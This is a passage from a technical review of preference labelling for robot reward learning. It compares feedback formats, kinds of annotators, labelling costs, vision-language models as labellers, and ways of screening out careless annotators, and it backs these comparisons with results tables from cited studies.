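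In the toast example, the annotator can now choose the spatula attempt for hygiene and the other attempt for handling the toast. These answers don't contradict each other, but they don't show which criterion matters more, whereas an overall verdict at least gives a hint. Asking for high scores on everything avoids that question only if the robot can be both hygienic and careful. If it can't, the user still has to choose between the two when setting the scores.

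On the toast task, annotators compared 295 pairs of attempts and made 1,477 separate judgements, about five per pair. They used 41 labels, but many were synonyms, and Torne and colleagues grouped them into six topics. Plating quality, hygiene and speed each came up more than 280 times, or in nearly every pair. The policy was trained on only five criteria: those three, smoothness and damage to the toast. The annotators therefore used far fewer distinct criteria than labels, and a researcher might have thought of most of these criteria in advance.

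Each judgement took about half as long as a single overall verdict, because the annotator watched the videos once and then answered several questions. Torne and colleagues measured a speed-up of 1.85 times per judgement, so five judgements on a pair would take about 2.7 times as long as one overall verdict.

Torne and colleagues do not describe their annotators. They credit three of the paper's four authors with collecting data and preferences for the real tasks and do not mention recruiting anyone else, so the authors may have done all the labelling. People who know the robot well can probably name useful criteria faster than strangers, but they also expect a particular method to win.

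### Do separate criteria help, or just the extra labels?

Five answers per pair contain more information than one, so better results might simply come from having more labels. Torne and colleagues tested this by training two versions on overall verdicts. One used as many pairs as their full method. The other used roughly as many labels, so annotators had to judge several times as many pairs. On the toast task, this second version had 1,492 overall verdicts. Both trained the policy in the same way as the full method, but with one score instead of several.

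The table shows how often each method succeeded on a real robot arm, with 20 attempts per task. The imitation method copied the demonstrations and the successful attempts.

| Task | Imitation | Overall verdict, same pairs | Overall verdict, similar number of labels | Separate criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay a table | 65% | 64% | 77% | 94% |
| Put toast on a plate | 30% | 0% | 10% | 70% |
| Fold shorts | 25% | 25% | 30% | 55% |
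| Put a cube in the requested bowl | 29% | 43% | 19% | 81% |
| Average | 37% | 33% | 34% | 75% |

Separate criteria beat imitation, the next best method, by 38 percentage points. Collecting more overall verdicts raised the average by one point, so very little of the gain came from having extra labels.

The cube task distorts these averages. It tests whether the robot puts the cube in whichever of three bowls the user requests, and an overall verdict cannot represent that request. Without this task, the averages are 30% for overall verdicts on the same pairs, 39% with more labels and 73% with separate criteria. More labels then add about 9 points, and separating the criteria adds another 34. With so few attempts, the 9-point gain could be chance, but the 34-point gain is about five times its standard error. That standard error covers only variation between attempts, and retraining the policies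 might also change the results.

The comparison on folding shorts was less exact because the numbers of labels did not match. Matching them would have taken 2,390 overall verdicts, which Torne and colleagues found too expensive. They stopped at 1,336, which had already taken longer to collect than the separate judgements. The comparison is more realistic in one respect, because a team with a fixed labelling budget would face the same limit.

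The simulated results are mixed. In one task, a robot had to put bread and a can into the correct boxes, in the right order and without dropping them. Separate criteria gave a success rate of 0.84 ± 0.09, compared with 0.79 ± 0.06 for a matching number of overall verdicts. The difference is within the error, so this task gives little evidence that separate criteria help.

Separate judgements helped much more in a task where the robot had to place a nut on the right-hand peg quickly. The recorded attempts included fast placements on the left peg but only slow ones on the right. With separate judgements of speed and choice of peg, the policy learned to combine speed with the correct peg and took about 253 time steps. With the same number of overall verdicts, it took 392, about as long as the slow recordings would suggest.

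The value of detailed judgements also depends on how the software uses them. In another comparison, Torne and colleagues kept their multi-criterion reward model but averaged its scores and trained the policy to imitate high-scoring attempts more strongly. This policy succeeded only 18% of the time on the bread-and-can task, far less often than the policies trained on overall verdicts. The two training methods also differ in other ways, so averaging may not be the only cause. Still, a project could collect detailed judgements and then lose most of their value in training.

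None of these experiments tests whether annotators should choose the criteria themselves. Three of the four real tasks used predefined criteria, and the simulated reward models had one fixed output per criterion instead of taking text as input. Annotators on the toast task chose their own criteria, but no comparison group used a fixed list. Torne and colleagues report that as the robot got better at folding shorts, annotators moved from judging whether each fold happened to judging wrinkles and alignment. They credit this shift to annotators writing their own criteria, but they also list the task among those with predefined criteria. A long fixed list might therefore allow the same shift.

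### Saying how a clip should change

People can also use free text to suggest an improvement. In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a person watches one clip and types a remark such as "move slower" or "move farther from the stove". The remark shows which quality should change and in which direction, which a rating of the same clip wouldn't.

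The software first has to learn what such remarks look like in the robot's movements. It trains on pairs of recorded trajectories, each with a sentence describing how the second differs from the first. One network turns each trajectory into a list of numbers, φ, and another turns the sentence into a list of the same length, ψ. Training adjusts both networks to increase

P(sentence fits) = 1 / (1 + exp(−ψ · (φ₂ − φ₁)))

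The dot between ψ and the bracket means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. The total is large when the change from the first trajectory to the second points in the same direction as the sentence. After training, adding the numbers for "move slower" to those for a clip should give the numbers for a slower version of the clip.

When a person makes a remark, the software constructs a hypothetical clip at φ + ψ and records that the person prefers it to the one they saw. It can then train the reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula as usual. The software also assumes that people mention the most important improvement. If someone says "move slower", it records that they prefer the slower clip to hypothetical clips that follow other possible remarks, such as "move farther from the stove". This assumption may be wrong, because people might mention whatever is easiest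 to notice or describe. In simulation, the reward model learned better with both kinds of preference than with either alone.

Hirota and colleagues compared remarks with ordinary comparisons on a real robot arm that had to pick up a spoon while avoiding a pan. Ten people gave 20 answers in each format, and half of them started with each one. After every five answers, the reward model chose what it considered the best trajectory, and the person rated it from 1 to 5. These ratings were higher overall with remarks, and the difference was statistically significant. Scores in the final survey were 23.9% higher on average. Participants also said whether they were satisfied with each format:

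| Satisfied with | Remarks | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Time efficiency | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Convenience | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Adaptability | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Writing a remark, including typing, took 11.3% less time than making a comparison. People watched half as many clips when writing remarks, so typing must have used up much of the time they saved. Speaking the remarks might save more. Pressing a button is easier than composing a sentence, which would explain why more people found comparisons convenient.

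The time measurements don't include the preparation. For this one task, Hirota and colleagues collected 321 trajectories and 496 sentences, most of which they used to train or tune the networks. They built the training examples from three measured features: the arm's speed, its distance from the pan and its success with the spoon. Remarks about objects that were not in this data may not work. Each remark can also address only one feature, but "Be careful around that stove" could mean moving more slowly, staying farther away or both.

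The reward model also only picked from 32 recorded trajectories, and the robot did not learn a new policy. Each person saw up to 20 of these trajectories while giving remarks. The study therefore shows that remarks can help the software find a trajectory someone likes, but training a policy to produce new behaviour is a harder test.

Hirota and colleagues also tried using remarks without a reward model. After each remark, the software searched for a recorded trajectory that differed from the current one in the requested way. In simulation this improved the robot's behaviour but never reached the best trajectories, because each search used only the latest remark and the software could keep returning to earlier trajectories. For example, a request to keep away from the pan could undo an earlier request to slow down. Learning a reward from all the remarks together avoids this.

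### Giving a reason for a choice

Annotators can also keep the ordinary comparison and add a reason. The reason can help when two features always occur together. Suppose an annotator always prefers clips in which the robot picks up the larger of two boxes, and the larger box is always red. The reward model can then predict every answer from colour alone. If it relies on colour, it will favour the wrong clip when the larger box is blue and the smaller one is red. More comparisons of the original kind won't reveal the mistake.

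In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) add a written reason, such as "the cube is larger", to each choice. Their method, ReCouPLe, turns the reason into a direction in the space where the network represents clips. It splits each clip's score into a part along this direction and a remainder, and trains the reward model so that the first part accounts for the choice.

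Suppose the reward model scores the preferred clip 2 points higher, with 0.4 points coming from size, the annotator's stated reason, and 1.6 from everything else, including colour. The ordinary formula gives the annotator's choice a probability of 88%, so training has little left to correct. ReCouPLe calculates the probability from the 0.4 points alone, which gives 60%, so training widens the gap due to size. The stricter of its two versions also adds a penalty proportional to 1.6², which pushes the rest of the gap towards zero. The looser version only encourages the stated reason to matter more than everything else.

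Hwang and colleagues tested this with a simulated arm that had to handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red when the arm picked it up and always blue when the arm placed it in a bin. Each task had 1,000 training comparisons. The researchers then swapped the colours and measured how often the reward model still scored the correct clip higher.

| Training | Picking up, colours swapped | Placing, colours swapped |
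|---|---|---|
| Comparisons from one task | 54% | 83% |
| Comparisons from both tasks | 60% | 82% |
| Reasons added as an extra training goal | 62% | 80% |
| Strict ReCouPLe | 82% | 94% |
| Strict ReCouPLe, reasons for 25% of pairs | 78% | 94% |

Reasons helped only when the software used them to separate size from colour. Adding them as an extra training goal made almost no difference, and the looser version of ReCouPLe did little better, at 63% and 81%. With the strict version, giving a reason for every fourth comparison worked nearly as well as giving one for every comparison. If the same holds for people, annotators could write reasons for only a quarter of their comparisons.

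Reasons also reduced the number of comparisons needed. Strict ReCouPLe reached 73% on picking up with 200 comparisons per task, while training without reasons reached 69% with 2,000. However, the test strongly favours reasons, because Hwang and colleagues deliberately tied size to colour within each task. With more varied clips, the comparisons alone would show that colour doesn't matter.

Their tests with four tasks show this effect. The larger cube was red in two tasks and blue in the other two. After the colour swap, reward models given exact measurements of the cubes averaged 86% accuracy with comparisons alone and 88% with strict ReCouPLe. With camera images, the averages were 71% and 99%. Reasons may therefore be most useful for reward models that learn from video, which contains many more irrelevant details that a model could pick up.

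ReCouPLe also helped a little with a new task. After training on pushing an object, pushing it around a wall and lifting it over a wall, the reward model judged clips of lifting without a wall. Its accuracy was 66% with strict ReCouPLe and 55% with comparisons alone, while guessing would give 50%. The test used only 100 pairs.

A program made all the choices and supplied all the reasons in these experiments. In the cube tasks, the reason was always correct. In the wall tasks, the program picked a reason at random, favouring the parts of the true reward that had contributed most to the choice. People don't have such a breakdown of their own choices. Someone who chooses on a hunch may write "it was smoother" because that sounds sensible, and ReCouPLe would then train the reward model to reward smoothness.

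Even an honest reason can cause errors in the strict version if it is incomplete. Suppose an annotator prefers the robot with the spatula "because it is more hygienic", although it dropped the toast. The penalty then pulls together the scores for everything else in the two clips, as if dropping the toast made no difference. Hwang and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend the looser version when clips differ in many ways. Separate criteria avoid the problem because the annotator can also record that the preferred robot handled the toast worse.

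### Does writing a reason make annotators more accurate?

Writing a reason might improve an evaluator's choice, even if no software uses the reason. *RobotArena ∞* (Jangir, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports such an effect. The benchmark builds simulated scenes from videos of real robots, runs different policies in them and ranks the policies by people's comparisons. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk made 8,749 comparisons for it. It is separate from RoboArena, although evaluators in both had to explain their preferences.

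Jangir and colleagues required written explanations to keep workers attentive, and they write that this "led to more accurate human annotations". They give no figures, and they do not explain how they measured accuracy, describe a group that worked without explanations or report how long the writing took. The improvement is plausible, but the paper does not show how large it was or whether the explanations caused it.

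Accuracy is also hard to define here, because a preference between two mediocre attempts may have no correct answer. Jangir and colleagues used ten pairs with known answers as an entry test, but they had picked these pairs for their obvious differences, so people would answer correctly with or without writing a reason.

It isn't even clear what kind of writing helped. In the main text, workers explain their choice, but the appendix describes an interface in which they first wrote what each robot did and then chose. Describing both attempts beforehand forces people to watch both videos, whereas explaining a choice afterwards may only lead them to defend it. An experiment could separate these effects by randomly assigning people to describe first, explain afterwards or write nothing, then comparing their answers on difficult pairs that experts had already judged.

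Such an experiment would also need to measure time. Suppose that writing raises accuracy from 80% to 90%. For evenly matched pairs, this increases the information in each answer from 0.28 to 0.53 bits, so writing is worthwhile only if it less than doubles the time per answer. Comparing two short clips takes a few seconds, and typing even a brief sentence would take longer, so writing would not be worthwhile. But if annotators spend a minute watching two complete attempts, ten more seconds of writing would easily be worthwhile.

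## Who does the labelling, and what difference does it make?

The same clip can get different labels from the person who built the robot, a contractor with a page of instructions and a stranger recruited online. These people differ in what they know about the robot, what they care about and how much they cost. Software can also supply labels, but it makes different mistakes.

### Researchers who label their own clips

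Researchers can label clips themselves without hiring anyone or writing instructions. Christiano and colleagues hired contractors for most of their robot tasks but ran short of time, so one of the authors labelled two of the eight, a reaching arm and a running robot called Cheetah. The authors also gave all the answers for behaviours that had no reward formula. Besides Hopper's backflip, they used 800 comparisons to teach Cheetah to move forward on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach a car in the video game Enduro to stay level with other cars.

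Authors know what behaviour they want and what the software does with each answer. When Hopper cannot yet flip, an author may favour a clip in which it leans backwards, because that is a step towards a flip. A stranger might call the two clips equally bad. The authors' success in teaching the backflip therefore did not show that anyone else could, although White and colleagues later had six people who did not know the task teach it.

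Authors who do the labelling also know which method they hope will win. This weakened Choi and colleagues' test of ranked lists, but it matters little when the aim is only to show that a robot can learn at all.

### Contractors with written instructions

The contractors who worked for Christiano and colleagues read a one- or two-sentence description of each task, then compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips. This took between 30 minutes and five hours per experiment. Before judging an Atari game, they had to play it for five minutes, because short clips often don't show what a game is about.

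Nobody can play a simulated robot in the same way, so the instructions explained what to watch. For Hopper, they defined the robot's centre as the joint closest to its pointy end. Contractors were to prefer the clip in which this joint moved further right, and to use its height to decide close cases. In the task with two linked pendulums on a cart, both pendulums had to point up while the cart stayed near the middle of its track. Such rules let contractors start quickly but, as with Ant, leave little room for their own preferences.

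On the robot tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as scripted ones to equally efficient, except on Ant, where they did better. In most of the Atari games, human labels worked about as well as the same number of scripted labels or slightly worse. Often, 5,500 human labels worked about as well as 40% fewer scripted labels (about 3,300). Christiano and colleagues suggest three possible causes for the shortfall: mistakes, differences between contractors who labelled the same training run, and the uneven pace of labelling. When several contractors work at once and then nobody does for hours, many labels cover one stage of training and few cover the next. Better scheduling could even out the pace.

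### A crowd with no robotics experience

Yuan and colleagues hired about 100 people for Uni-RLHF. They were 18 to 45 years old, came from many professions and had never done research in robotics or reinforcement learning. Each received a task description, standards for judging, and five examples that the researchers had labelled and explained in detail.

To test whether this preparation helped, the researchers collected expert labels for 300 clips from a driving simulator in which a car had to turn left across a junction. Five crowd workers then labelled 100 clips in each of three conditions. Their answers matched the experts' better when they had seen the worked examples than when they had read only the task description. Adding a filter that discards work scoring too low on items with expert answers raised agreement to 98%.

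The gain from the examples suggests that beginners can learn a standard from very little teaching. The 98% is harder to interpret, because filtering out people who disagree with the experts raises agreement with them. The figure also measures only how well the crowd reproduced the experts' standard. If the experts had overlooked something that matters to passengers, such as hard braking, a well-trained crowd would probably overlook it too.

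Yuan and colleagues then compared driving policies trained on three kinds of reward. The hand-written formula combined eight factors, and the scripted annotator used that formula to answer comparisons. The table shows success rates averaged over three training runs.

| Driving task | Hand-written reward | Scripted comparisons | Crowd comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising | 71% | 55% | 62% |
| Turning left | 53% | 52% | 70% |
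| Handling a cut-in | 85% | 81% | 80% |

On the left-turn task, crowd labels clearly did better than scripted ones. Yuan and colleagues think that people take a wider view of the situation than scripted annotators, which they consider short-sighted. This fits Knox and colleagues' finding that people consider where the vehicle ends up as well as the reward collected during the clip.

The crowd had no such advantage in nine simulated walking and running tasks, where the effect of using crowd labels instead of scripted ones depended heavily on the training method. The researchers tried six combinations of reward model and training algorithm, and scored the policies on a scale where 100 is expert performance. In three combinations, the average scores with crowd and scripted labels were within one point of each other. In the other three, the average with crowd labels was 4 points higher, 8 points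 higher and 23 points lower.

### Online panels, volunteers and specialists

Online panels let researchers reach many strangers at once. Jangir et al. and Knox et al. both used Amazon Mechanical Turk. Panel members usually have no contact with the research team, so a misunderstanding can last through the whole session.

Mirenzi and Admoni (2027, *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*) used Prolific, another panel, to recruit 101 people who taught a simulated robot to lay a table. About 72% were under 35, so even an open panel can poorly represent the people who might own such a robot. Everyone completed a tutorial with two practice objects before the main task.

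The participants could see the correct layout, and they built their own pairs by dragging a fork, a knife and a cup into a better and a worse arrangement, instead of judging clips that the software chose. This uses knowledge that ordinary comparison leaves unused. When the software chooses the pair, the answer is not known in advance, so it provides at most one bit of information on average. A person who knows where the cup belongs can choose a pair that rules out three quarters of the remaining possibilities, which provides two bits. In simulation, an ideal teacher needed about half as many rounds as software that chose its own questions.

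Part of this advantage disappeared when four simulated teachers took turns without seeing one another's lessons, because they taught things the robot already knew. Brief messages about what the robot had learned recovered some of the loss. With human teachers, the best kind of message also improved learning, but only slightly. People who only answer the software's questions don't have this problem, since the software keeps track of what it has learned.

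Laboratories also rely on volunteers, as Cao and colleagues did, and volunteers are often students or co-workers. A laboratory can brief them in person and answer their questions, which helps when the robot is unfamiliar. But volunteers who know the researchers may try to give the answers they think the researchers want, and students are usually younger and more used to technology than the public.

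Specialists are most useful when a good result is hard for others to recognise, as with the expert who rated vegetable peels for Lin and colleagues. They may also care about things that users don't. A robotics engineer may penalise an awkward arm angle because it strains a joint, while users may ignore it, as one participant in Lyu and colleagues' study did. A factory that pays for repairs may want the engineer's labels, but a robot that hands cups to patients should also satisfy the patients.

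### What does a label cost?

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 Atari labels cost $36, or less than one cent each. They assumed the US minimum wage and about five hours of work without breaks, or 3.6 seconds per answer, so the figure may differ from what the contractors earned.

In a recent comparison, Mirenzi and Admoni paid participants $12 an hour. The table shows what 5,000 labels would cost at this rate, using labelling speeds measured in other studies in this report.

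| Task | Seconds per label | Hours | Pay at $12 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Atari clips, comparison (Christiano and colleagues' estimate) | 3.6 | 5.0 | $60 |
| Short robot clips, rating (White and colleagues) | 4.3 | 6.0 | $72 |
| Short robot clips, comparison (White and colleagues) | 6.9 | 9.6 | $115 |
| Complete attempts, ordinary interface (Lyu and colleagues) | 11.7 | 16.3 | $196 |
| Complete attempts, FARPLS (Lyu and colleagues) | 16.3 | 22.7 | $272 |

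These sums exclude platform fees, training, rejected work and the hours researchers spend writing instructions. Even so, annotators' pay is a small expense when clips last a few seconds. It rises quickly with longer videos and harder questions, which is why Torne and colleagues stopped early when collecting overall verdicts on folding shorts. With a physical robot, the recordings may cost far more than the labels, because somebody has to set up each attempt, watch the robot and put the objects back.

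### Do experts and lay people choose the same clips?

There is little evidence on how the choice of annotators affects the labels. Yuan and colleagues had experts and crowd workers label the same driving clips, but the two groups agreed most after the researchers had taught the workers the experts' standard and filtered the answers. This shows that lay people can imitate experts, but not that they have the same preferences.

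A better test would have both groups label the same robot clips without worked examples or filtering. Researchers could then sort the disagreements by cause. If experts notice a slipping grip that lay people miss, better instructions or a closer camera should help. If both groups see the slip but only the experts mind it, training won't resolve the disagreement, and the researchers have to decide whose opinion counts.

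Experts may also disagree with the reward formula. Yuan and colleagues cite earlier work by Kim and colleagues, who collected small sets of expert labels and found that these often differed from scripted labels. A scripted annotator is therefore a doubtful substitute for an expert, although researchers sometimes treat it as one.

### What papers leave out

Many of these comparisons between annotators are difficult because papers describe the robots in much more detail than the people. Christiano and colleagues print their instructions in full and say which tasks an author labelled. But they don't say how many contractors they used, thanking four by name "and other contractors", and they estimate the cost of labels instead of reporting actual pay. Yuan and colleagues say in their main text that the workers were paid, but not how much. Torne and colleagues do not describe their annotators at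 all.

Who labelled the clips and how they were paid affect what readers can conclude from the labels. A thousand labels from 50 people are better evidence of what people in general like than a thousand from one person, though the latter may record that person's taste very precisely. A fixed fee per label rewards speed, whereas an hourly wage doesn't. Papers can report these details briefly, as Mirenzi and Admoni do by giving the recruitment platform, hourly pay, number of participants, ages and exclusions in one short paragraph.

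### Vision-language models as annotators

A vision-language model can compare clips at any hour, without the boredom that can affect human annotators. In 2024, Yufei Wang and colleagues introduced RL-VLM-F, in which such a model compares the final images of two attempts and picks the better one. A final image can show that a door is open, but not that the robot's arm hit the frame while opening it.

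*PRIMT* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the model more visual information and adds a second judgement. A vision-language model receives selected frames from each attempt, including those where the robot pauses, changes direction sharply or begins a new phase. A language model receives the same attempts as lists of numbers, such as the positions of the gripper and the door. The researchers used GPT-4o for both.

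The software queries each model several times, changing the order of the clips, and takes the most common answer. It then calculates a confidence score by averaging the model's mean stated confidence in that answer and the proportion of times it gave that answer. For example, if three of five answers favour clip A, with an average stated confidence of 0.9, the score is (0.9 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.75. Inconsistent answers therefore lower the score even when the model's stated confidence is high.

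If the two models agree and at least one is confident, the software accepts their answer. If they disagree, it gives more weight to the vision-language model when the clips look very different, and to the language model when the movements differ more over time. If neither is confident, it records no preference. Four pairs from a door-opening task illustrate why the researchers wanted both models.

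| What happened | Vision-language model | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Both attempts failed, but one arm moved steadily towards the handle | Could not decide | Chose that arm |
| Both succeeded, but one arm hesitated and drifted back | Missed the difference | Chose the smoother attempt |
| One gripper held the handle, the other the hinge side | Chose the correct grip | Called them equal |
| Only one attempt opened the door | Chose that attempt | Called both successful |

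The last mistake is particularly serious because a person watching the video would be unlikely to make it. The language model inferred success from coordinates that looked plausible.

To compare the models with people, Wang, Zhao and colleagues collected expert labels for 200 pairs of clips in which an arm presses a button. Both models were generally more accurate when the clips differed more in the respect each handles best. People also have most trouble with similar clips. For the other accuracy measurements, the researchers used a scripted annotator, so an answer counted as correct if it matched the reward formula. By that standard, the volunteers in Cao and colleagues' study who preferred lower-scoring clips would have given wrong answers.

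On eight simulated tasks, PRIMT's policies did better than those of other methods that use model-made labels. They performed nearly as well as policies trained on scripted labels, and better on two tasks. The labels don't account for all of the improvement, because PRIMT also has the language model create extra trajectories for training. Giving one model all the images and numbers together worked poorly.

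*R2S-Eval* (Wang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to rank finished policies rather than train new ones. For each pair of videos, the model describes the smoothness, progress and visible contact in each, then compares the descriptions without information about which policy made which video. The researchers report that its judgements agree with human preferences. Imperfect labels are less of a problem for ranking than for training, since random mistakes tend to average out over many comparisons of the same two policies. But details missing from a description cannot affect the choice, and the model has to pick a winner even if the attempts are equally good.

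### Agreement between models is not agreement with people

Teams sometimes check one model against another. *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026) had three vision-language models rate robot trajectories and chose two as judges because they agreed better with each other, though only moderately. This guards against one model's peculiarities, but both models can still make the same mistakes.

Even agreement between models can be hard to get. In *Same Goal, Different Words* (2026), two automatic annotators described 864 videos in which a model had predicted what a robot would do next. The table gives their raw agreement and *kappa*, which corrects agreement for chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect.

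| Question | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Which object moves? | 59.1% | 0.398 |
| In which direction? | 48.6% | 0.108 |
| Where does it end up relative to other objects? | 20.1% | 0.077 |
| Does the robot possibly release it? | 93.4% | 0.026 |

Kappa is more informative than the 93.4% agreement here because releases were rare, so two annotators who almost always answered "no" would agree about 93% of the time by chance. Predicted videos can be blurry or physically odd, and people might struggle with them too. In *RoboGaze* (2026), people and models looked for failures in 914 clips from such video generators, and both found much the same kinds of failure difficult. Still, an annotator that cannot reliably tell where an object ended up is a poor judge of whether the robot completed its task.

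Labelling mistakes can spoil a large collection of recordings. Liang and colleagues wanted to use SOAR, a set of robot attempts for which a vision-language model had supplied the success labels. Some labels were wrong, and some tasks were impossible in the scene or had already begun in the first frame. The researchers tested another vision-language model as a filter on a small set they had checked by hand, then used it to remove 45% of the recordings.

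In a separate test, Liang and colleagues used progress scores from several models to detect failures in 100 attempts by a real robot arm. They measured detection with F1, which is close to 1 only if a method catches most failures and raises few false alarms. GPT-5 mini averaged 0.33, while their own reward model, Robometer, averaged 0.81. GPT-4o and GPT-5 mini are no longer the strongest models, and newer ones may do better. A team can check this by having people label a few hundred of its own clips and comparing their labels with a model's.

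### Comparisons from existing recordings

Liang and colleagues built Robometer's automatic comparisons from more than a million recordings of people and 21 kinds of robot. They used three rules to decide which of two videos is better:

- **Different results.** If two robots attempted the same task, the successful attempt beats the failed one, or the attempt with more recorded progress beats the one with less.
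- **Different tasks.** The software picks two videos of different tasks and shows the instruction for one of them. The video that matches the instruction wins.
- **Rewinding.** The software takes part of a successful video and makes a worse version that runs backwards, either entirely or after playing forwards first. The original wins.

All videos have eight frames, so the reward model can't use their length as a clue. The model also learns to estimate how far a task has progressed at each frame.

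The researchers tested Robometer on new recordings of failed, mediocre and successful attempts. They used Kendall's tau to measure how well its scores ordered the attempts. Tau is 1 when the order is correct and around 0 when the scores are unrelated to the correct order.

| Training data | Order of attempts (tau) | Average score gap between success and failure |
|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.31 | 0.08 |
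| Progress and comparisons, no failed recordings | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Progress and comparisons, with failed recordings | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The comparisons helped even without failed attempts, and adding real failures helped further. Robometer also worked as a reward for training a real robot arm, whose success rate at putting a bowl on a table rose from 20% to 85% after about 45 minutes of training, measured over 20 test attempts.

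People still did some of the work. RoboArena's human evaluators provided the progress scores in one part of the collection. Liang and colleagues also found that operators often kept recording after a task was finished, so they watched ten recordings from each source and marked when the task was complete. This took about two minutes per source, far less than labelling every recording would have taken.

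The rules take little effort to apply because they use only information already in the recordings, but this also limits what a model can learn from them. They cannot be used to tell which of two successful attempts was gentler if both earned full marks. Rewinding can also mislead, since stirring a pot looks much the same in reverse. And as Liang and colleagues acknowledge, a model given only video may miss a weak grip or excessive force until something visibly goes wrong.

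## How are careless or confused annotators caught?

Some annotators press buttons without watching the clips, some watch closely but misunderstand the task, and some see a video that keeps freezing. No single check catches all of these problems, so researchers usually combine several. Naderi and Cutler (2025), in *Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms*, list four kinds of check that earlier work recommends: screening people before they start, testing them during the work, recording how they behave, and filtering their answers afterwards.

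### Comprehension tests

A comprehension test checks whether annotators know what the robot is supposed to do and what counts as a mistake. It catches people who have misunderstood the instructions, but not people who understand them and later stop paying attention. Ideally, annotators take the test before labelling, as with the ten obvious pairs that Jangir and colleagues used as an entry test.

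Knox and colleagues tested participants only after they had compared paths in the delivery game. The test had seven questions, such as what happens when the van hits a sheep and whether driving into a roadblock is ever a good choice. A correct answer earned one point and a partly correct answer earned half a point. The researchers discarded the data of everyone who scored below 4.5. They also discarded the data of anyone who had ever preferred a path that hit a sheep to one that did not, since hitting a sheep was the worst outcome in the game.

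Of 143 participants, 58 failed the survey. Another 35 passed it but had preferred hitting a sheep at least once. The researchers discarded the work of both groups, 65% of the participants, which left 50 people and 1,812 preferences. All the participants had met the entry requirements on Amazon Mechanical Turk, which included an approval rating of at least 99% and 100 completed tasks. A good record on a platform evidently doesn't guarantee that someone will understand a new task. At $5 per participant, the researchers paid $14.30 for each person whose answers they kept. A test before the labelling would have saved some of this money and given them a chance to explain the rules again.

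The sheep rule caught people whom the survey had missed, but it allowed no mistakes. If a careful person judges ten pairs of this kind and presses the wrong key 2% of the time, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. A rule that allowed one mistake would keep nearly all such people.

### Who is left after the exclusions?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used a similar survey when they tried to influence people's answers. The cut-off was 4.5 out of 7 in the experiment that displayed scores beside the paths, and 3.5 out of 6 in the experiments on training and question wording. In the later experiments, the last pair also served as an attention check, in which only one path had the worst possible outcome. The end is a good place for a check because people are likely to be most tired then.

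Both research teams chose their cut-offs by looking at a histogram of the scores and balancing good comprehension against having enough data. A score of 4.5 therefore has no special meaning, and a slightly different cut-off might have left a different group of people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues lost the discarded data from the first experiment, so they don't know how many people they removed. The table shows the numbers for the main training and wording experiments.

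| Experiment | Group | Took part | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | No special training | 19 | 9 | 10 |
| Training | Trained in partial return | 19 | 9 | 10 |
| Training | Trained in regret | 11 | 1 | 10 |
| Wording | Neutral question | 20 | 11 | 9 |
| Wording | Question aimed at partial return | 18 | 9 | 9 |
| Wording | Question aimed at regret | 22 | 13 | 9 |

The researchers replaced the people they removed until the groups were equal in size. In the wording experiment, they could not find a tenth suitable person for one group in time, so they used nine people in each group.

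Groups of equal size may still not be comparable. Only one of the 11 people trained in regret failed, compared with about half of those in the other two training groups. With so few people this could be chance, but the lessons on regret may also have helped people understand the game. If so, the experiment compares almost everyone who learned about regret with only the half of the control group who understood the game best. Uneven exclusion can undo the similarity that random assignment should have created.

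Excluding annotators also affects whose preferences the labels represent. People who fail a comprehension test may be careless, but they may also be less fluent in the language of the instructions or less used to video games. *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons* (2021) lists limited English among the causes of unreliable answers from crowd workers. This matters less for Knox and colleagues, who wanted to know how people apply rewards they have learned and so could not use answers from people who had not learned them. But if a company building a household robot excludes people who find its instructions confusing, it loses the preferences of people who will also live with the robot, possibly including most of the older users.

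Clearer instructions would keep more of these people. Researchers can also set the cut-off in a pilot study, compare the ages and backgrounds of the people they keep and remove, and report whether the results change when they include everyone.

### Worked examples

A worked example shows annotators how to apply the instructions to an actual pair of clips. This prevents confusion about the standard but doesn't help with people who aren't watching. In the left-turn driving test by Yuan and colleagues, worked examples significantly improved the crowd's accuracy, and a filter based on expert answers then improved it significantly again, up to 98% agreement with the experts. If the same five workers labelled clips first without examples, then with them and finally with the filter, some of the improvement may have come from practice.

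The experts were the paper's authors, and their written rules determined most of the answers that the workers had to match. A car that reached the finish beat one that didn't, and a car that crashed or left the road lost to one that stayed on it. Otherwise the faster car won, although annotators could answer "equal" if the average speeds differed by less than 0.2 metres per second. Workers had to follow these rules even if they would rather ride in the slower car. Such high agreement would be much harder to reach if workers were asked which car they would prefer to ride in.

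Yuan and colleagues also checked labels during annotation and revised the task description to address common problems. This helps confused annotators, but labels from before and after a revision may follow different standards. Relabelling a few early clips would show whether the standards differ.

### How many gold questions are enough?

A gold question is an ordinary-looking pair of clips for which experts have already chosen the correct answer. Researchers mix these questions into the work to detect annotators who guess, lose concentration or misunderstand the task at any point in a session.

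The result depends partly on luck, especially with few questions. Suppose an annotator answers each gold question correctly with probability p, independently of the others. With 20 questions and a pass mark of 16, the probability of passing is

P(pass) = Σ C(20, k) pᵏ (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 16 to 20

Here k is the number of correct answers, and C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 20 answers are correct. The table gives this probability for three annotators and several test lengths. The pass mark is 80%, except when the test has only one question, which the annotator must answer correctly.

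| Gold questions | Pass mark | Right 90% of the time | Right 70% of the time | Guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.93 | 0.38 | 0.055 |
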